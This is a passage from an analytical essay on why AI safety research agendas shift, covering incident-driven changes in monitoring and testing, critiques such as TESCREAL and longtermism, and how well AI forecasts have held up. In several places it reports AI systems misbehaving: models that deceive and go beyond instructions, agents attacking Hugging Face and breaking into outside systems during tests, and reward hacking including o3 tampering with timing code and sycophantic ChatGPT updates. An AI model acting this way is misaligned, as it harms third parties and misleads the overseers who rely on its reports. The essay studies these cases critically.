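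Commercial needs support the same conclusion as the technical evidence, because customers don't want an agent that does things they haven't authorised. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond its instructions. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as a normal decision about a model that wouldn't have been good for users. Containing agents was also a commercial opportunity, and Nvidia had just launched its own tools for doing so.

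Political pressure came too late to explain the first steps but may have affected later ones. Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic after its August post, complaining that the company had not begun reviewing its records until two days after OpenAI's disclosure and might never have found the incidents on its own. Anthropic has acknowledged that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review.

The companies have tried to influence politics in turn. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training, which OpenAI was already doing. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI later proposed common rules for the industry because a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Such rules could make everyone safer, and they would also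 impose on OpenAI's rivals some of the burdens it had already accepted.

Technical evidence is the most likely reason for the changes in monitoring, containment and testing, and employers' interests probably made them easier to approve. This conclusion is only moderately certain because either cause would have led to nearly the same behaviour. The broad agenda hardly changed, since Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* listed security, safeguards, alignment and policy as its priorities before the incidents, and Anthropic listed the same four afterwards.

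### Distortion or learning

Researchers who suddenly change topic after an alarming event may be learning from it, even if they seem to be panicking. In the toy model of the graduate's choice, an incident might raise her estimate of a project's value to society (s), its career reward (r), or both. It might also lower the cost (c) by providing records to study. Her change of topic is a response to evidence if she learns from the incident something new about how much harm a failure can do. If the incident only makes the topic fashionable, r rises while s stays the same, and she changes topic because of the news rather than the danger.

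By this standard, much of the response was learning. Anthropic had seen milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness before, and said that the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. The behaviour was rare. The three incidents it disclosed in July comprised six test runs, found in a search of about 141,000 records, a rate of roughly one run in 23,500. But a company that runs agents millions of times can't ignore failures at that rate if a single run can damage someone else's systems.

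OpenAI had gone through a similar process on a smaller scale. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how staff using a new model saw failures that the company's tests had missed. Without pressure from a public scandal, OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access.

Responding to incidents can distort research by focusing it on repeats of past accidents. Anthropic has added a test that imitates one of the incidents, a badly configured exercise with no permitted solution. In simulations of that kind, the model from the most worrying incident took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models may be safer in general, or only in situations that resemble the publicized incidents. Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

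The work that these changes displaced also matters. Product engineers did much of the work for Anthropic's security drive, and OpenAI gave safety research priority when it restarted work in more secure systems. Delaying new features for customers does little harm to safety research. If the companies had taken people from work on biological weapons risks, the same response would be much harder to defend.

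### Ideas that were already there

In all four cases, the idea came before the event that made it prominent. Christiano proposed prosaic alignment four years before GPT-3, RLHF existed five years before ChatGPT, the institutes were testing for security risks before politicians renamed them, and researchers had proposed safety cases before the incidents. The political scientist John Kingdon found something similar in American government in the 1980s, where people who already had solutions waited for a problem to attach them to. Present events seem to affect which ideas get money, staff and official approval more than which ideas people have.

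Older work also tended to continue after the agenda changed, including agent foundations, tests of dangerous abilities and Anthropic's four priorities. No single cause explains every case. Technical evidence explains much of three cases but almost nothing about the institutes' names. Commercial needs explain the spread of RLHF but very little of what MIRI did.

But the research agenda changed in all four cases, and looking only at such cases biases the comparison. As an invented example, suppose 40 alarming incidents occur and companies change their research after four of them. Someone who studies only those four will find an incident before every change and may conclude that incidents strongly influence research, even though research didn't change after the other 36.

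A fair test would also include cases in which pressure failed to change the agenda. Lazar and Nelson called for a sociotechnical approach in *Science* in 2023, yet the company papers that Strauss and colleagues counted up to 2025 moved further towards aligning and testing models before release. The 2024 proposal for safety cases also looked like a failure until 2026, and someone choosing cases in 2025 would have counted it as a good argument that OpenAI had not acted on.

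## Critical readings of how AI safety describes the future

OpenAI and Anthropic justified their new priorities in 2026 partly by describing what AI might soon be able to do. Grunwald thought people could learn about the present by analyzing such descriptions. In a reflexive assessment, a reader does this by looking for the present-day assumptions, interests and values that an author brought to a statement about the future.

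### Five questions to put to a text

A reader can start with these questions:

1. Who speaks, and from what position?
2. Which present trend does the author extend?
3. Which values make an outcome good or bad?
4. Who is absent?
5. What action now does the picture justify?

Suppose the head of a drug company writes in 2026 that AI will cure most cancers by 2035 if regulators stay out of the way. She would profit from lighter regulation. She assumes that recent progress in designing molecules will carry over to the whole process, although trials in patients may not speed up at the same rate. She values cures more than protection from unsafe drugs, and she doesn't mention the patients a rushed trial might hurt. Her forecast gives a reason to relax the rules now, nine years before anyone can check it.

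A reading can establish what she assumes and omits, because other people can compare these answers with her text, but it can't show that her forecast is false. She could have every motive to exaggerate and still turn out to be right about cancer. Every text leaves out almost everything, so an omission isn't always a fault. It matters if including the missing people would change the conclusion, as it might here if rushed trials killed many patients.

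### The argument from eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the research institute DAIR after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. According to TIME, the institute studies both the AI industry's dependence on poorly paid workers and the beliefs of the people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do almost any intellectual task. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about Gebru's paper with Émile Torres, DAIR complains that chief executives promise that utopia is imminent, for a price that Sam Altman put at $7 trillion.

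Gebru and Torres published the paper in *First Monday* in 2024. It asks why AGI became such an important goal, and the answer has four steps:

1. Companies are trying to build AGI although nobody has defined it well enough to test whether it is safe.
2. They took this goal from a family of overlapping movements, which Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.
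3. These movements grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and they kept many of its discriminatory attitudes.
4. The resulting AI systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their makers use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should give up on AGI and work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

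There is good evidence that these movements helped start the pursuit of AGI. For example, DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI ran under its earlier name. But companies now expect to sell AGI, which is a simpler reason to build it. As with RLHF, the work may have begun because of ideas and reached its current scale because of profit. One test would be whether companies whose founders had no connection with these movements pursue AGI less eagerly.

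Transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, also has a historical link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the term "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In 2002 Nick Bostrom included "dysgenic" pressures in a list of threats to humanity, meaning that intellectually gifted people might have too few children, though he thought this far too slow to matter.

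We can't infer how people use an idea today from its origin. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, but researchers who calculate correlations don't thereby adopt his views on breeding. Gebru and Torres need separate evidence that the old attitudes survive and that they cause the harm. Filters that wrongly flag African American English are harmful, but a filter trained on biased data would make the same errors even if its developers had no connection to transhumanism.

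Globaia, which has compiled definitions from Gebru and Torres's paper, points out that the paper's claim is about the ideologies driving the race to AGI, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies. A DeepMind engineer who has never heard of cosmism is therefore not a counterexample. MIRI is a more serious challenge to the claim, because it came out of the same movements but now wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, which is close to what Gebru and Torres recommend. People with that background can invoke safety to argue against building AGI as well as for it.

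The best part of the argument is about testing. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what loads it has to carry, but nobody can write a complete list of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Companies can test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, but a system that passes may still be dangerous in some way nobody thought of. This objection doesn't depend on eugenics, and it applies to anyone who wants AGI, whatever their reasons.

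### One approach to existential risk

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp called the study of global catastrophes vital but argued that existing approaches weren't fit for purpose and might even increase harm. Both worked in the field when they posted the paper, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

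Cremer and Kemp mainly criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach. In a later version of their paper, published in a book (Cremer and Kemp 2024), they say that this approach dominates the field and depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions. It defines existential risk as the loss of very large amounts of value rather than as human extinction. Most people don't share its values, they argue, although researchers in the field often speak of humanity as a whole. They add that the approach suits the interests of elites who contribute to the risks. They want the field to include more kinds of people and methods, and to give the public more say in its policies.

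If ten billion people lived good lives for a million years but never developed their technology further, this could be a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition of existential risk, because they never fulfilled their potential. Someone who cared only about preventing extinction would call it a triumph.

People's view of what is at stake also affects which measures they will accept. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered constant surveillance of everyone as a way to stop a small group from destroying civilisation. He didn't recommend introducing it, but a government official who believed trillions of future lives were at stake would find it easier to justify than one who didn't.

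Whether the field's values are unusual matters only for some questions. A biologist's moral views don't affect whether a virus could kill everybody, but they do affect whether she would run a small risk of releasing it to speed up a cure, and the people who would share that risk could reasonably expect a say. Cremer and Kemp's proposal fits this distinction, because they want researchers to study what could cause extinction separately from the ethics of which futures are best.

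Their description of the field may have become less accurate since 2021, as the disagreements among the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* suggest.

### How longtermism can narrow the futures people consider

Critics also charge that longtermism narrows the range of futures that researchers take seriously. A calculation from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) shows how this could happen. Bostrom took 10¹⁶ as a cautious estimate of how many people could live on Earth in the future. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives on average. Saving a million people for certain would be worth a hundredth as much.

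If a researcher accepts this arithmetic, a future in which AI leaves half the world poor for a century barely matters unless it also changes humanity's chance of survival, so she has little reason to describe it in detail. Longtermists do consider some futures without extinction, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, because these would last forever, unlike most injustices.

The usual reply is that people can fear extinction without being longtermists. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk* (2022) that most people don't need a theory about distant generations to care whether they and everyone they know will die. Killing everybody would also be terrible under most moral theories, whether because of the suffering and lost happiness or because nobody consented to it.

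How well this reply works depends on how large the risk is and how much we can reduce it. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, Bostrom's tiny reduction would save 80 lives on average, and many health programmes could do better. But a policy that cut the chance of extinction by a full percentage point would save 80 million on average. Someone can therefore make extinction risk a priority without longtermism if they think the danger is large and that we can reduce it, but not if they think we can reduce it only by a minuscule amount.

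People who call for caution often leave distant generations out of their argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development, in case they are needed later. The employees cited emerging risks and the competitive pressure that keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Some of them may be longtermists, but the letter's reasoning doesn't depend on longtermism.

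### A call to slow down and a forecast of slow change

Critics usually ask such questions of texts they already dislike. Asking them of two texts with opposite expectations is a fairer test of how much the questions reveal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI companies must slow down. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

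Amodei runs a company that builds the systems he warns about, so he knows things about them that outsiders don't. He also has a lot of money at stake. Devor reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that Anthropic had filed in June to sell shares to the public that autumn. Narayanan and Kapoor had no such company, but they had made their names with *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book about exaggerated claims for AI, and they would look wiser if AI disappointed people. Amodei supports his case partly with Anthropic's posts, and Narayanan and Kapoor support theirs partly with their earlier review of about 50 uses of prediction software.

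Amodei extrapolates from the recent pace of AI progress. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, in July. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

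This would require progress to continue at a rate that Amodei has observed for only a few months, and the agents to become more capable without becoming better behaved. Amodei says he is assuming a similar level of misbehaviour, but that assumption may not hold because OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their monitoring after the attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. After Edison opened his first central power station, nearly 40 years passed before electricity visibly raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs. In one of their AI examples, a tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.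 They also cite a study that found 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei's is about what AI systems will be able to do and Narayanan and Kapoor's is about how fast people will put them to use. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so both forecasts could be right about offices and hospitals.

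The main disagreement is about harm that can happen before anyone adopts a system. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks come mainly from deployment, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model. The damage was small, so the incident doesn't refute a claim about where most risk lies. It does show that much of their case depends on this claim, which further incidents could test.

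Both texts appeal to values that few readers would reject. Amodei hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of one that became curable a few years later. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to remain in control of AI and worry that it will increase inequality. Amodei disagrees with them about which mistake would be worse. He fears that powerful AI will arrive before the safeguards are ready, though he also considers delay harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

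The word "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay may influence readers more than the argument does. A reviewer for Jotwell thought it could become a catchphrase for disaffected legal scholars and policy experts. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor consider electricity normal too. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, questions whether the word suits a view that seems to allow for machines taking over much of people's work within a few decades. In *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critic says the essay is popular because people, the critic included, want it to be true. That might explain why the essay spread, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

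Countries appear in Amodei's plan mainly as rivals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports keeping advanced chips from China so that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States. The columnist Aditya Sinha objected in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* that every method of slowing China would also slow countries such as India. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

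Narayanan and Kapoor mention copywriters and translators only in a parenthesis, though many have already lost work. A transition that takes decades can still ruin people in a particular trade, which is easy to miss in an average for the whole economy. They also decline to describe what might come after the advanced AI they discuss, because they think this would be as futile as predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They are candid about the limits of their knowledge, but they leave out the systems that people like Amodei worry about most.

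The texts therefore justify different policies. Amodei wants outside evaluators in every leading AI company, coordination among companies in democracies on safety standards and the speed of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that the social effects of technology are hard to foresee. AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many had predicted hadn't materialised. The Jotwell reviewer notes that their argument doesn't count against laws on existing harms such as deepfakes.

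### Whom a coordinated slowdown would help

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. He says the company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and that governments would require its competitors to adopt tests and audits it already uses.

A slowdown could lengthen Anthropic's lead. To use invented numbers, a rival that needs three months to match Anthropic's best model would need six if both companies worked at half speed. Anthropic could then sell the better model for longer before having to pay for a new one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* complains that small companies might never catch up if they had to meet the same requirements with less money.

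If governments limited how capable a model could be, rather than how fast companies could work, rivals could catch up while Anthropic waited at the limit. Sinha observed that none of the three executives who quickly endorsed Amodei's essay had named a rate of progress. Without one, it is hard to say how much any company would gain or lose.

Anthropic also has interests that a slowdown would harm. It was about to sell shares to investors who expected rapid growth, and slower progress would probably mean slower growth. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on the story about AI. Many shareholders and suppliers would therefore have reason to object. Outside evaluators might report embarrassing incidents. Sinha, who takes the charge of self-interest seriously, adds that the Pentagon blacklisted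 Anthropic in March, and that companies don't usually control a regulator that is punishing them.

Anthropic would lose much more by slowing down alone than by joining a coordinated slowdown, because its competitors would keep going. Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both a sincere and a cynical person in his position would want coordination. Karpf similarly says that nobody can read the essay neutrally, since people who trust Amodei will see responsible leadership and people who don't will see salesmanship.

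Whatever Amodei's motives, Karpf objects that evaluators invited by Anthropic lack the power of bank supervisors, whose presence a government requires and can enforce with fines. Karpf also expects the evaluators to apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn. Amodei suggested METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative objected that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reported that Anthropic had since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

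Evidence about Amodei's sincerity would have to come from cases in which safety and profit conflict. Karpf thinks the sale of shares is already such a case, because Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay it. Amodei (2026) claimed in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and said that it had begun working with embedded evaluators. Outsiders could learn more from whether an evaluator's objection ever delays a profitable model.

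In the same essay, Amodei called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes people can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Karpf mainly fears the power of AI companies, while Mowshowitz mainly fears what AI itself could do, but both noticed how much Amodei relies on companies doing their jobs well. The legislation Amodei proposed in November, which includes audits and speed limits, would reduce that reliance if a government passed and enforced it.

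## Tests of whether those descriptions mislead

Amodei's critics showed that he could gain from the slowdown he proposed. Critics of AI safety often explain where a belief came from without giving the further argument needed to show that it is mistaken.

### When a belief's origin counts against it

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), the philosopher Guy Kahane set out the general form of arguments that discredit a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. Applied to AI safety, the argument would run like this:

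1. Researchers believe that advanced AI is dangerous because of their employers, funders and friends.
2. These influences would have led them to believe it whether or not it was true.
3. Their belief is therefore unjustified.

The argument depends on the claim that the influences would have had the same effect if AI were harmless. Without that claim, it is an example of the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a belief merely because of its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by a fire and dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is not evidence about molecules, but chemists later confirmed the ring by other means.

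Most beliefs have social causes. A medical student believes that washing her hands prevents infection because her teachers told her so, and she is justified because they would have taught her something else if the evidence had been different. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a more troubling example in 2000. He and other students at Oxford had accepted a distinction about language that students at Harvard mostly rejected, and he suspected that he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. Both groups knew the same arguments, so they probably disagreed because of the people around them.

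Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that deception by AI models is a serious danger, and then learns that a researcher at an AI company believes it is. If 90 percent of people in the researcher's position would believe this whether or not it was true, the reader has learned nothing about the danger and should stay at 20 percent. If 90 percent would believe it when it was true but only 30 percent when it was false, the reader should move to about 43 percent. The company pays the researcher in both cases, so the reader can't tell from her pay which case applies.

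An article in The Wire, an Indian news outlet, asked why the people who profit from AI were leading the warnings about extinction or, in its words, why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". One explanation it offered was that warning of a hypothetical threat demands less of companies than dealing with the harm they already do. It also argued that there was no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form hostile intent or escape every attempt to contain it. That argument is about the technology, so evidence can count for or against it, and it looks weaker now that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into outside systems during tests.

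Sceptics have interests as well. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) lists Jensen Huang among those who disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models. An academic who can't afford to train large models may find it comforting to think that such models don't matter much. Sociologists who build careers on finding social causes for other people's beliefs have an interest too. If having an interest were enough to discredit a belief, hardly anyone in this dispute would have a credible one.

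### A problem that researchers named in 2016

One way to test whether AI safety researchers' beliefs follow the truth is to look at what they expected before there was evidence to check it against. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. It described five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designer didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess might switch off its camera.

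An example soon followed in December 2016, when OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. It circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, sometimes by tampering with the code that timed its work.

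Reward hacking has affected products too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and attributed the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward hacking was also one reason Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April 2026.

This prediction was correct but fairly safe. Economists and management scholars had pointed out in the 1970s that people exploit badly chosen targets, and programmers already knew of software that did the same. The prediction is more impressive because it held for systems that hardly resembled those of 2016. It was made with robots and game-playing programs in mind, and the problem turned up in chatbots and coding assistants.

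Researchers may have written so many papers on reward hacking because they were looking for it. Amodei and Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, went on to help develop the training methods that companies now use, and their colleagues knew what to watch for. But researchers' expectations can't explain the complaints about ChatGPT's flattery, which came from ordinary users.

The paper's other problems have a more mixed record. Systems do fail in conditions unlike their training, as the authors expected, but statisticians had known that for decades. Safe exploration, the problem of keeping a system from doing damage while it learns by trial and error, mattered little for early chatbots because they learned from text, where a wrong guess did no harm. It may matter more for agents that learn by using real computers.

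Other early worries came to little, and listing only the successes would make almost any group look prescient. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a language model, partly because it feared people would mass-produce fake news with it. It released the model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published year-by-year predictions about AI up to 2026. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date might take them for a slightly garbled history, but that the predicted rise in AI propaganda had not happened.

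Both failures concern what people would do with AI, whereas reward hacking concerns what a system does in training. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of election manipulation fits the same pattern. If the pattern holds more widely, AI safety researchers may be better at predicting how machines behave than how voters and propagandists do. Three cases can't establish this, and the propaganda may still come, because later experiments have shown that chatbots can change people's political opinions.

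The thought experiments with which the field began are harder to score. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a machine that is given the goal of making people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Some critics count this as a failed prediction because today's chatbots can recognise that nobody wants it. But Bostrom had written that the machine might understand what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it. When METR asked o3 about one of its tricks, the model answered that the user wouldn't have wanted it. The model understood the aim and cheated anyway, which supports Bostrom's point on a small scale.

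### How forecasts have done

Forecasts with numbers and dates are easier to score. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project's own review, reports that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

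The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts, together with "superforecasters", people with a good record of prediction. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives another example. The table compares some of these forecasts with the results.

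| Forecast by | What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Best score on a set of coding problems, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI Futures Project | Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| AI Futures Project | When a leading company would be worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Median expert | Best score on a harder set of coding problems, 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
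| Median expert | Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

A group that fears AI predicted somewhat faster progress for 2025 than occurred, while a broad panel predicted slower progress. The AI safety community's mistakes don't all point towards faster progress, as they should if its culture simply made its members exaggerate. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, estimated when people could afford to train human-level AI. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective that found her close on spending and the price of computing. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the real figure was nearer 200 percent, an error that made dangerous AI look further away.

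The individual grades could easily have been different. The best score on the AI Futures Project's coding problems was 72 percent when the scenario came out, so it rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, about a fifth of the predicted pace. Revenue beat the forecast. Overall progress was 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace when averaged by category, but 75 percent when the fifteen predictions are averaged individually, because seven of them concern computing power. The authors prefer the lower figure, to their credit. Progress in the length of tasks that AI can complete was 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of their model, but 66 percent of the pace in the graph they published, which contained an error.

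By August 2026 the grade had improved. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, and Kokotajlo used about 75 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included a coding score that had lowered the average. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026 and the leading American company to be secure against criminal hackers, and neither had happened.

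The panel's worst miss is also less dramatic than it looks, because the relevant set had only fifteen problems, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post explained. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent by solving five of them, while the experts had in effect expected about two. However, an earlier study by the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, so the miss probably reflects a real tendency to underestimate progress.

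Most of these forecasts concern what AI can do and how much money it makes. The scenario's claims about danger are much harder to grade. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that nobody can grade a sentence such as "the model was aligned" until something goes seriously wrong. *AI 2027* could therefore be right about every benchmark but wrong about whether machines would turn against people. Even ordinary predictions can take years to settle. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong (that freely available models would fade), and the other four as open or too early to grade.

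### Learning or overreacting

Forecasters who follow the evidence should change their minds when it changes, and the AI Futures Project has done so several times. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing The Guardian, reported that the group now expected AI to write software autonomously in the early 2030s rather than in 2027. Ten months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all thought an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress.

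Their main reason was an investigation by METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. But Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that guess from the public report, so outsiders can't judge how much it should have changed anyone's mind.

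Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, worried that some people were overreacting to the report, and complained that others were only now making revisions they should have made months earlier. Probability theory offers a way to distinguish the two mistakes. A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is:

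probability now = expected probability later

Suppose she gives a 40 percent chance that AI will automate programming by the end of 2029. She thinks the coming year is equally likely to bring strong progress, which would raise her estimate to 60 percent, or weak progress, which would lower it to 20. The average is 40, so she is consistent. If she thought she was equally likely to end the year at 60 or 40, the average would be 50, and she should say 50 now. She can expect her estimate to change, but she shouldn't expect it to rise or fall on average.

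A forecaster's revisions provide a test that doesn't depend on who she is or who pays her. If her upward revisions tend to be followed by more upward revisions, she is reacting too slowly to news. If they tend to reverse, she is overreacting, perhaps to whatever is getting the most attention that month.

The size of her revisions can also show whether she overreacts to news. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that a rational forecaster's squared changes in probability, added up until the question is settled, should average p × (1 − p), where p is her first estimate. For a first estimate of 40 percent, this is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If she moves from 40 to 70, back to 40 and up to 70 again, her squared changes already total 3 × 0.3² = 0.27. Unusual news could cause this on one question, but if her totals average more than expected over many questions, she is overreacting.

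A big jump in a forecast can be rational. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 percent chance to an acceleration of the kind METR found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a surprise would raise a forecaster's probability of an early date from 40 to 88 percent. In the other 96 percent of cases, her probability should fall to 38 percent, because 0.04 × 88 + 0.96 × 38 = 40. Her forecasts will usually drift towards later dates and very occasionally jump towards earlier ones, which an observer could mistake for complacency followed by panic.

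The test needs repeated forecasts of the probability that one fixed event will happen by one fixed date. The dates that forecasters publish aren't enough, because most are medians, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and a rational forecaster's median can move predictably. Someone who thinks each year brings a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough will always have a median between six and seven years away. In nine years out of ten nothing happens, and her median moves a year later although she has made no mistake.

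The AI Futures Project's dates also refer to different things. The group has forecast a "superhuman coder", an "automated coder" and a "superhuman AI researcher", which it defines differently. In August 2026 it announced that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, its published materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, though some of the authors had assumed there would be none. A change in date may therefore partly reflect a change in the milestone or in the assumption about slowdowns.

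The Forecasting Research Institute has better data, because it asked the same people the same question twice, nine months apart. The question was where AI's effect on society by 2040 would rank on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Hype could have caused this, but so could nine months of rapid progress. All 264 lived through the same events, so their answers are closer to one observation than to 264. It would take many questions over many years to show whether such revisions are predictable.

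### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Even an accurate warning could mislead people by taking their attention from something worse. Nordmann complained of this in 2007, and critics of AI safety often say that talk of extinction distracts the public from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim experimentally in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

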